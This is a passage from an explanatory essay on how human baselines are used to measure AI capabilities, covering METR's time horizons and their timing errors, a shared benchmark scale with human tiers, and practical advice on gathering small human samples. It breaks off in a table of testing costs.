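ARC-AGI-3 compares a model's moves with a person's moves on the same level. METR instead times people on software tasks to find out how hard each task is, then expresses a model's ability as a length of time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

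A time horizon doesn't rank the model against people, so nobody has to estimate where the people METR timed stand in a population. But the horizon still depends on their speed. If METR had timed faster people, every task would look shorter, and the model would have a shorter horizon for the same answers.

### From completion times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) first gives each task a human completion time, usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.

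A model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. If β = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so real models' curves are about as steep as the β = 1 curve or a little flatter.

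The curve averages over tasks, and a model's success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

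### The people METR timed

The 2025 paper uses over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The people who did the longer tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

| Tasks | Human time | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 longer tasks (the HCAST and RE-Bench sets) | 1 minute to 30 hours | 558 | 286 (51%) |
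| 66 short tasks (the SWAA set) | 1 to 30 seconds | 249 | 236 (95%) |

One short task is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names, while an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The people worked in the same software environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the short tasks in a special web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds or more, which would badly distort the measured time for a two-second task.

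For the seven RE-Bench tasks, METR fixed the time and measured the score. People had eight hours to do as well as they could. A model succeeds if its score matches the average for people who worked for seven to nine hours. The people were allowed to use AI tools, so this standard may be a little high.

Even the measured times reflect more than a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore involve only five minutes of programming.

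Of the 169 tasks in this count, 148 had human attempts. Researchers estimated the times of the other 21.

### Counting only the successes

METR used the times of the 286 successful attempts at the longer tasks and left out the other 272. (An appendix lists about 460 attempts instead of 558, which would make the success rate 62%.) We can't learn how long a task takes from a failed attempt, but we can often infer that the person would have needed longer than they spent.

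Suppose four programmers try a task. Two finish, after 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and two give up after 6 hours. The task's recorded time is 3 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 4.5. If the other two had carried on and finished after 10 and 15 hours, the geometric mean of all four times would have been about 6 hours. The recorded time is about half that, so a model that solves the task gets credit for a 3-hour task instead of a 6-hour one.

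Using only successes therefore tends to make horizons too short. The people who finish are also likely to be better programmers than the average person who tried, which would shorten the recorded times. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded. Newer models are the ones that solve those tasks, so METR may also have underestimated how fast models improve.

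METR left out the failures partly because measuring how the chance of success grows with time would have taken far more attempts. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of relevant expertise. The payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and switch to a task they expected to pay more, much as the bonuses did in the ARC-AGI trials. If someone gives up after 20 minutes out of boredom, we learn very little about whether the task takes one hour or ten.

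The number of failures makes it hard to compare models with these people directly. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the people's results and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the participants for up to 8 hours per task. The paper calls this estimate artificially low.

A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, makes such a comparison by finding the task length at which the success curves of Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's contractors cross. They cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Its author takes this to mean that Claude had basically caught up with the contractors, who weren't well motivated. But if motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves would cross at only 35.9 minutes. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves their crossing point a long way.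 In a survey of such metrics for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham warns of the same instability in a related measure.

### Times that nobody measured

Estimated times have become more important as models have improved. The larger suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people an estimated eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the 14 such tasks in the original suite.

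METR estimates the human time for a task that nobody has tried or finished. The estimate may come from an expert, from similar tasks with measured times, or from a trial run that didn't follow the usual rules.

The new suite made the horizons look more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gives an estimate of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of the interval is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old suite. But the interval covers only chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the model's attempts went. It doesn't include errors in the human times, so it could narrow even as the share of long tasks with measured human times fell from 43% to 16%.

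Kwa and colleagues made a small check of the estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that annotators had sorted by expected time. Four problems in the "under 15 minutes" group took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that the paper assigns to this group. Two problems in the group for one to four hours took between two and three hours each, close to the assigned two hours.

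The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which may explain why their estimates for the quick fixes were much too low. These errors distort the trend as well as the individual horizons, because weaker models mostly solve the easy problems. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.83 to 51 minutes, but only sixfold on METR's own tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but Kwa and colleagues think the underestimated times probably explain part of the gap.

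In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry ran a larger check using tasks that had both an estimate and later successful attempts. He could therefore treat the measured times as the right answers, like those to the calibration questions in Cooke's method. He found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of about three for a single timed person.

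If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, as Barry assumes, about half of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two. That share is 37% for the time measured from one person's successful attempt and about 12% for the geometric mean of three people's times. In a forum comment, Barry also reports second-hand that only 60% of the estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three, whereas his March figures imply about 70%.

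The estimates for the longest tasks may be worse than this, because the check works only for tasks that somebody finished. Those are probably easier to estimate than tasks that everyone failed or that nobody wanted to try.

### Why random errors make the best models look better

Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times, because a task is more likely to be in that group if someone has overestimated its time.

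Suppose 40 tasks really take four hours and 8 really take sixteen. In each group, half of the estimates are right, a quarter are twice too long and a quarter are twice too short. Ten of the four-hour tasks and two of the sixteen-hour tasks are then estimated at eight hours. A model that is good at four-hour tasks but can't do sixteen-hour ones would appear to solve most eight-hour tasks.

Random error in the task times pushes the horizons of the strongest models up, whereas counting only successes pushes them down. To measure the effect of the error, Barry added more of it to the task times, refitted the curves, and measured how much the horizons grew. He then extended the trend backwards to estimate what the horizons would be with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on the suite at the time, the horizon fell 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For models before Opus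 4.5, the errors made little difference.

Barry warns against relying on the exact figure. Adding the same amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. He can't rule out any correction between 0% and 60%. As a simpler check, he treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. Some models' horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons.

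METR now says that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring those times with three attempts at each of 30 tasks would take 3,600 hours if the tasks averaged 40 hours, which is more than the total time of all the human attempts in the 2025 paper.

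### What an error of a factor of two does

The horizon depends only on the ratio t/h. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the fitted horizon also doubles, and the curve fits the model's results exactly as well. METR couldn't detect such an error from those results.

Because horizons grow exponentially, we can convert an error of this kind into time. If the horizon doubles every D months and all human times are too long by a factor of c, models appear to be ahead of where they really are by

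D × log2(c)

months. METR's January suite gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, or a little over four months. With D = 4, a model that appears to have a four-hour horizon would be affected as follows:

| Human times too long by a factor of | True horizon | Models appear ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3 h 12 min | 1.3 months |
| 2 | 2 h | 4 months |
| 3 | 1 h 20 min | 6.3 months |
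| 4 | 1 h | 8 months |

A factor-of-two error in a model's time horizon therefore matters a lot to someone who wants to know what that model can do, but much less to someone forecasting over several years. Kwa and colleagues, using their slower doubling time of about seven months, calculate that halving o1's horizon would delay the date at which models can do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

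An error that affects only the long tasks is harder to deal with. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at tasks with a measured time of 4 hours, and on 20% at tasks with an estimated time of 16 hours. The logistic curve through these two points gives a horizon of 8 hours. If the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, the horizon is 5.7 hours. The estimates were off by a factor of two, but the horizon was off by a factor of 1.4, or two months of progress, because the point for the measured tasks didn't move.

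The measured tasks constrain a stronger model's horizon less. If a model succeeds on 95% of attempts at the 4-hour tasks and 60% at the 16-hour ones, its horizon is about 20 hours, longer than both task lengths. If the tasks estimated at 16 hours really take 8, the horizon is only 8.9 hours. The same error in the estimates now changes the horizon by a factor of 2.2, or more than four and a half months of progress. Extrapolation makes the errors larger, as it did for the newer model that outscored our competitive coder.

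Such an error also changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose horizons appear to have doubled six times in two years, but the newest model's estimated horizon is twice its true length and the oldest model's is right. Then there were only five doublings, and the doubling time was 4.8 months instead of four. In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa credits Cunningham with a similar warning. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the estimates could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

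### Whose completion time?

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault also criticize METR for using single human figures. METR publishes one completion time for each task, and they ask which person's time it is.

They would prefer a curve for each person that gives the chance of completing a task within any time limit. For example, one programmer might have a 70% chance of fixing a bug within an hour and a 75% chance within eight hours, because they either see the answer quickly or never find it. Another might have a 30% chance within an hour and a 95% chance within eight. So the second programmer is worse with an hour but better with eight. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would be behind the first programmer at both time limits, but ahead of the second at one hour.

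With curves like these, one could ask whether a model performs like a particular kind of person with a particular time limit, and whether the match holds for other tasks. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault think this is plausible but say nobody has shown it. It would also be hard to test, because people can't usefully repeat a task and each curve would have to combine results from many similar tasks. They accept a single completion time per person as a reasonable compromise and mainly want METR to report the times of different people.

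Cunningham's survey describes a similar curve, which gives the score people reach on a task after any amount of time or money. METR's horizon uses one point on this curve. Using the whole curve would get more information from each attempt, but it is difficult to measure, partly because people work differently when they expect to have a week instead of a day. Scoring unfinished work can also be expensive.

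Kwa, of METR, writes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors whose times METR uses. If they were twice as fast, a horizon measured in their hours would be half as long. He adds that different conventions for human times, such as using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

The second part is familiarity with the code, which made a much larger difference in a small test. METR took real problems from one of its own software projects and compared the people who maintain it with outside contractors:

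| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, with a poor solution | 6 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, with small flaws | 19 |

The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Problem 11 needed only simple comments in ten files, and a maintainer did it in five minutes, but none of the three models METR tried completed it in about 30 attempts. Four problems from one project are too few for a reliable ratio. Still, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

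If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on other software too, the range Kwa and colleagues report, a model with a one-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes in maintainers' time. The difference is equivalent to 9 to 17 months at a doubling time of four months, which is more than for any row in our table of timing errors. A company deciding whether to give a model its maintainers' work would need the shorter horizon, though neither is wrong.

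## Human tiers on one scale for many benchmarks

METR's scale needs a human completion time for every task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a scale without human results, using published scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single line. This makes it possible to compare two models that nobody has run on the same test. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the line, treating each group as one more model.

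Putting human tiers on one scale is appealing when human data is scarce. One benchmark has scores from crowd workers, another from doctoral students and a third from a medallist, and none of these people took the others' tests. If a common scale could connect these scores, a few of them would be enough to match every model on the scale to a human tier.

### How the scale works

Each model has one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

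score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a much weaker one scores close to zero, and a much stronger one scores close to 100%. Epoch AI compares ability to a chess player's rating and difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 2, but only 56% if it is 0.5.

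Ho and colleagues fitted abilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 real scores. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that took both sets of tests, but this requires plenty of overlap. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, more models had abilities much higher or lower than expected.

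One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain about 81% of the variation on average. There are exceptions. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising countries from pictures.

### Fourteen scores for five groups

The lab sorted published human scores into tiers and removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for models. It then fitted the curve to the remaining benchmarks, which it describes as mainly technical and scientific.

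| Tier | Ability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

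For a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty halfway between the generalists and the experts, the curve predicts scores of 5% for average humans, 27% for generalists, 73% for experts, 87% for the committee and 99% for top performers. GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, is at 2.81, between the experts and the committee. The lab concludes that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

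Ho and colleagues' own rule would exclude four of the five tiers from the data, because only the skilled generalists have scores on more than three benchmarks. The committee shares no benchmark with any other tier, so its position relative to the experts depends entirely on how models did on the tests each group took.

The scores also differ in how they were obtained. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate based partly on guesswork, and the committee's 79.6% is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another. The lab acknowledges that sample sizes, incentives, time limits and tools varied widely. It cites Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that human baselines must be more rigorous and transparent.

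The difference between the two GPQA scores for specialists shows roughly how uncertain their place on the scale is. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored about 77% and 84% on GPQA Diamond and are 0.23 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, which implies a slope of about 1.9. At that slope, a score of 81.2% is a third of a unit above a score of 69.7%, or about seven months of progress by the best models.

### A forecast that depends on a geography game

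The lab expects models to reach the top performers' level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That level, 4.53, comes from two people: an olympiad medallist who took the MATH test and the best player of GeoBench.

GeoBench must be the main reason this tier ranks above every model, because the best models had already passed the medallist's 90% on MATH by early 2025. So the forecast is largely about when models will match one player at naming the country in a picture. The single scale also implies that this player would outscore chemists on chemistry questions.

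A ten-month interval is narrow for this kind of target. If GeoBench had a slope of 1 and the tier depended only on it, a best score of 85% instead of 90% would lower the tier by 0.46 units. At 0.55 units a year, that is about ten months of progress, which is the length of the whole interval.

A commenter on the lab's post objected that the tier names are misleading because average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab replied that the tiers describe accuracy on closed-ended tasks and don't mean that models can replace people in those tiers. That is a fair defence of the lower tiers, but "top performer" is still a misleading name for two people who each excelled at a different test.

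### When average people outranked the experts

The lab also ran the analysis with all the benchmarks, including the common-sense ones it had removed. In that analysis, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

Most of the average humans' scores came from tests that people find easy and models find hard, such as ARC-AGI and SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions. The scale's difficulty ratings come almost entirely from models' results, so a high score on one of these tests counts as evidence of great ability. The experts took tests like GPQA, which are hard for people too, and their scores don't reflect the common-sense questions they could have answered.

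In an invented example of this effect, models find a set of puzzles hard (difficulty 3, slope 1) and a set of science questions easier (difficulty 2, slope 2). The table gives the ability that best fits each group's scores.

| Group | Puzzles | Science | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people, puzzles only | 84% | – | 4.7 |
| Experts, science only | – | 81% | 2.7 |
| Average people, both tests | 84% | 25% | 1.9 |
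| Experts, both tests | 84% | 81% | 4.5 |

In the first two rows, average people rank far above the experts, although the experts would do at least as well on either test. Giving both tests to both groups corrects the order.

The lab tried to get the same result without testing anyone by adding "filler" scores, its own extrapolations of how the groups would do on tests they hadn't taken. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average humans, but the average humans' estimated ability was still too high. The lab suspects this is because it has no scores from average people on the hardest benchmarks.

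More data would help, but a single ability can predict scores badly even when the data are complete. In the example, average people have an ability of 1.9, which corresponds to predicted scores of about 26% on the puzzles and 47% on the science questions. They actually scored 84% and 25%. No single ability could fit both scores, because people find the science questions harder and models find the puzzles harder.

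Removing the eight common-sense benchmarks put the human tiers in the order the lab expected. This order is weak evidence that the scale works for people, because the lab had chosen the benchmarks so that humans and models would find similar things difficult. The distances between the tiers are even less certain, since they depend on the few scores in the table.

### Four abilities instead of one

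In September 2026 the lab replaced the single ability with four abilities and increased the number of tiers to nine. The new tiers are committees of average people, committees of skilled generalists, and two groups of high-school students.

A model or a group of people now has four abilities, θ1 to θ4, and each benchmark has a weight for each of them, a1 to a4. The expected score is

g + (1 − g) × S(a1θ1 + a2θ2 + a3θ3 + a4θ4 − d)

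Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, S is the S-shaped curve, and g is the score from guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The guessing term corrects a flaw in the first version, in which someone guessing at random on GPQA Diamond would have ranked above the skilled generalists who scored 21.9%.

The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- fluid intelligence, for visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI
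- scientific knowledge and reasoning, for tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath
- agentic capabilities, for long tasks such as software projects
- legacy question answering, for older tests that models had mostly solved by 2024

A model with four abilities can represent average people as good at puzzles and poor at science. It predicts scores left out of the fit far better than a model with a single ability does.

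The data alone was too sparse to determine the four abilities, because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The lab therefore added the constraints that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that a committee is at least as good as its members. It also assumed that each new model in a family would probably be better than the one before, although the scores could override this assumption.

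The first assumption guarantees much of the order that the earlier version got wrong, so the new version can't confirm that order. It made almost no difference to the predictions, which isn't surprising, since only about fifty of the scores come from people.

The lab also reclassified the olympiad medallist as a domain expert, and the estimated expert score on MMLU as a score for top high-school students. Both changes are defensible, but a group's position depends on which scores are in it, and the lab changed its view of where these scores belonged within a few months.

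### Two answers from the same data

The lab fitted the final version ten times, each time searching at random for abilities that could explain the scores. Six runs reached one solution and four reached another. The two solutions fit the scores equally well but place the human tiers differently.

| Ability | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Models ahead of every tier | Almost the same |
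| Fluid intelligence | Models probably ahead of average humans | Models still behind average humans |
| Agentic capabilities | Models reaching the skilled generalists | Models soon ahead of every tier |

The lab based its main forecasts on the solution that six of its ten runs reached, but this doesn't mean that solution has a 60% probability of being correct. How often a search ends at each solution can depend on where it starts and how easily it moves between them. We can't tell from this data whether models have passed average people in fluid intelligence.

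The agentic results are the least certain because the lab's data has no human scores on any of the three benchmarks that define this ability. The tiers' positions come from a few results on other tests and from the assumed order of the tiers. The two solutions differ by an average of 2.71 units across the nine tiers on this ability, compared with 0.04 on scientific knowledge and reasoning, where the experts alone have scores on about a dozen tests.

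Some of the forecasts have a similar weakness. The lab expects models to match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027, but no domain experts took any of the three puzzle benchmarks used to define fluid intelligence. The experts' position on the scale depends heavily on the assumption that they are at least as good as skilled generalists. Testing even a few dozen experts on ARC-AGI puzzles for an afternoon would give the forecast better support.

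The finding that models lead people in scientific knowledge is better supported. On a multiple-choice chemistry test, specialists in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Both solutions show this lead, although the lab says it reflects the breadth of what models can recall more than an ability to do science.

### Asking a language model about the world's population

None of the nine tiers measures what share of humanity a model would beat. Romero and colleagues try to estimate this from existing tests by taking a question that a known group has answered and asking a language model how the whole world would do on it.

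The data includes the school assessments PISA and TIMSS, the reasoning test ICAR, and a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older British adults. In one PISA question, pupils calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula. About 19% of the 15-year-olds tested got it right. The language model is given the question, that percentage and a description of the pupils. It then estimates the chance that a person chosen at random from the world's population would answer correctly in 2025, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors.

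Romero and colleagues convert the estimated share of people who succeed, p, into a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. A model's level then indicates how rare its ability is among people.

Romero and colleagues tested five language models by giving them the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asking them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test, which the researchers already knew. The table compares the models' errors with the error from using the subgroup's result unchanged.

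| Test | Average error with a language model | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | – |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The language models reduced the error on ICAR by 37% to 56%. On TIMSS, only two of the five did better than no adjustment, and by less than a point. The models also seem to have made the ranking of questions worse. The unadjusted results had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, while the models' estimates had correlations between 0.53 and 0.71. These figures may not be strictly comparable, since the 0.83 is an average over countries.

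The TIMSS errors also varied by country. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the language model's estimates gave almost no information about which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues argue that this shows the method fails predictably, as cultural distance grows. Even if so, most people live in countries culturally distant from the English-speaking ones where it works best.

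### From the test sample to the world

Predicting the results of everyone who took a test from a subgroup's results is much easier than predicting the world population's, because the subgroup is part of the full sample and the sample often consists of similar people. Three quarters of the participants in one large ICAR dataset lived in the United States, and their average age was 26. Nobody has tested the whole world population, which, as Romero and colleagues point out, includes babies and people with dementia.

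Without true answers, we can still check whether the language models agree. For the world estimates on TIMSS, Romero and colleagues report an average error of 8.8 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 43.2 points for GPT-5 Chat. The world population's true results are unknown, so these errors are presumably distances from the tested pupils' results. If both models were compared with the same figures, their estimates must differ by at least 34 points on average. On PISA, the gap between the two most different models is at least 20 points.

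An estimation error that is small for an easy question can also halve the level of a hard one. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 can answer a question, which puts it at level 3. If the estimate is 3 percentage points too high, it becomes 3.1%, and the question drops to level 1.5. These errors matter for today's best models because the hard questions are the relevant ones for them.

Romero and colleagues used the estimates to calculate a separate base for each kind of ability, which is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each extra level. The base is 32 for the amount of work a question requires, but only 1.26 for spatial reasoning. For understanding other people's minds, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, which would mean that more people can answer the harder questions. They attribute this to a shortage of examples, and they are probably right.

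The policy lab obtained some of their data but decided that extrapolating from them to the whole world was still too unreliable. Instead, it compared models with 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions. To represent a good pupil, it imagined one who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real pupils got right and misses the rest. It treated this pupil as roughly in the top fifth. By this standard, models overtook good pupils between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

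The imaginary pupil is probably better than a real one at the 80th percentile. If 30% of pupils can answer each of ten questions, the imaginary pupil gets all ten right. Real pupils miss different questions, so well under 30% of them would get a perfect score. Models may therefore have passed real pupils of this rank somewhat earlier than they passed the imaginary one. The comparison covers only one age group, but it uses real pupils' results and doesn't require a language model to estimate how other people would do.

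### Counting contest winners

School tests are too easy to place the strongest models. A 2026 forum post, which also supplied our contest figures for the MATH students, uses mathematics contests instead. It divides the number of American students who reach each stage in a year by the number of people born in a year, about 4.1 million, and converts the result into an IQ-like number:

100 + 15z

Here z is the z-score for the rarity, as in the example of the two programmers. The 7,000 students who qualify for the AIME each year are rated 144. About five American students a year win gold at the IMO, or 1 in 820,000, which corresponds to a rating of 171. In July 2026, two AI systems got perfect scores at the IMO under the same official marking as the contestants. An American gets a perfect score about once every two years, so the post rates the systems at 177 or higher.

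The calculation assumes that every student who could reach a stage entered the contest and reached it. Many able students have never heard of these contests, go to schools that don't offer them, or would rather do something else. The table shows how the numbers change if only some able students reach each stage.

| Stage | All able students reach it | One in three does | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
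| AIME | 144 | 139 | 132 |
| Olympiad team | 170 | 167 | 163 |
| Olympiad gold | 171 | 167 | 163 |
| Perfect olympiad score | 177 | 174 | 171 |

The IQ-like scale compresses errors at the top, as percentiles do. The small drop from 177 to 171 means that ten times as many people could match the system.

The assumption is wrong for the olympiad, because each country can send only six students. The United States would have at most six gold medallists a year even if sixty of its students were good enough. By the post's figures, about five of the six usually win gold, which suggests that some of those who narrowly missed the team could have won gold too. American gold medallists are therefore rare partly because the number of places is limited.

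Repeat contestants cause an error in the other direction. The three-time medallist from the MATH test would count three times despite being one person. If AIME qualifiers qualify twice on average, only about 3,500 different people from each birth year qualify, and the number for that stage rises from 144 to 147. This partly offsets the effect of able students who never enter, but probably doesn't cancel it.

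Contest counts are still easier to check than the world estimates. The counts are real, and a reader who thinks only one able student in fifty enters can redo the calculation in a minute. Readers can't check a language model's judgement of how people in Indonesia would do on a question this way.

However, the counts don't measure adults' ability. The post concludes that at most 50 people in the United States are comparable to the systems with perfect scores, which treats everyone's ability as fixed in high school. It counts a research mathematician who never entered a contest as unable to solve the problems, and a former medallist who hasn't done any mathematics for thirty years as still able. Testing a few dozen mathematicians on the 2026 problems, with the contest's time limits, would show whether the first error is large.

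## How to collect and report limited human data

Many benchmark makers can't afford to test a few dozen specialists. Suppose the designer of our invented coding benchmark has money for about ten people. Ten well-chosen people are enough for a rough percentile, but most of the decisions that make it believable come before anyone takes the test.

### Choosing the population and the people

The designer should begin with the claim the benchmark is meant to support, because that claim determines the reference population. A good definition of the population describes a group that a survey could count. "Programmers" is too vague, so we will use "everyone who wrote any code in the past year."

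The next step is to run a few existing models, which costs little and shows where human scores will be needed. If current models score 40% to 60%, the designer should look for people likely to score from 20% to 95%. More of them should score above the models than below, since newer models will probably do better and there may be no money to test more people later. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab says one obstacle to its human tiers is that benchmark makers have collected human scores inconsistently across difficulty levels.

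Two or three people should try the tasks before the main test, and their scores shouldn't count. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives developers an example entry in which three experts from outside the main sample take the test first, and their results determine the time limit. A trial like this can also expose unclear tasks and wrong answer keys.

### Placing people with a second test

Each participant should supply a result from another test whose score distribution is known, such as a contest rating or a university entrance exam. The designer must convert a rank among contestants into a rank in the reference population before using it.

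Even then, the rank on the second test is usually too extreme to use directly. People who do exceptionally well on one test tend to do a little less well on another. If the two tests have a correlation of r and scores follow bell curves, a person's expected z-score on the benchmark is

z = r × z2

where z2 is their z-score on the second test. Individuals vary around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

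If a coder is at the 98th percentile on the second test and its correlation with the benchmark is 0.7, the best estimate of the coder's benchmark percentile is about the 92nd. About two in three such coders would be between the 77th and 98th percentiles on the benchmark. The best estimate is the 97th percentile with a correlation of 0.9 and the 85th with a correlation of 0.5.

Ten people are too few to measure the correlation between two tests. If the correlation came out at 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, and choosing people from both ends of the score range would inflate the correlation. A better approach is to look for published correlations between similar tests and run the analysis with both a high and a low value.

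The designer should write down each person's placement as a range, with a reason, before anyone takes the benchmark. Otherwise the designer may be tempted to lower a strong coder's placement after one bad performance. Ideally, two people who know the field do this separately. Those with more time could use the Angoff or Cooke procedures.

### Keeping the conditions the same

People and models should get the same tasks, wording, tools and number of attempts. If a model gets three attempts at each task, people should too, or the designer should also report the model's score with one attempt. Some differences are unavoidable. People need a code editor and breaks, and a human time limit has no natural equivalent for a model. The designer should give people plenty of time, record when they solve each task, and report the differences.

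Payment should encourage people to try every task. In the ARC-AGI trials, people could earn more by moving on to easier puzzles. Giving people a fixed list of tasks and paying them by the hour, with a bonus for each correct answer, would remove most of that incentive.

In STREAM's example entry, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, which would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. The bonuses range from $50 for a score above 60% to $200 for a score above 80%, so even the largest adds only an eighth to a full day's pay. We doubt this would make a tired expert work much harder. The entry also reports how hard the experts said they had tried, and asking them this adds almost nothing to the cost of the study.

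### Splitting the test between people

A long benchmark can use up the budget quickly. The international school survey PISA and the US survey NAEP deal with this by matrix sampling, in which each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions. Pupils get different but overlapping parts, and the shared questions make it possible to put all the results on one scale.

Suppose our coding benchmark has 50 tasks that take half an hour each. The designer divides them into five blocks of ten, A to E. There are ten ways to choose two blocks out of five, so each of the ten people can get a different pair. Each block then goes to four people.

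| Plan | Hours per person | Total hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people take all 50 tasks | 25 | 250 | $25,000 |
| Ten people take 20 tasks each | 10 | 100 | $10,000 |
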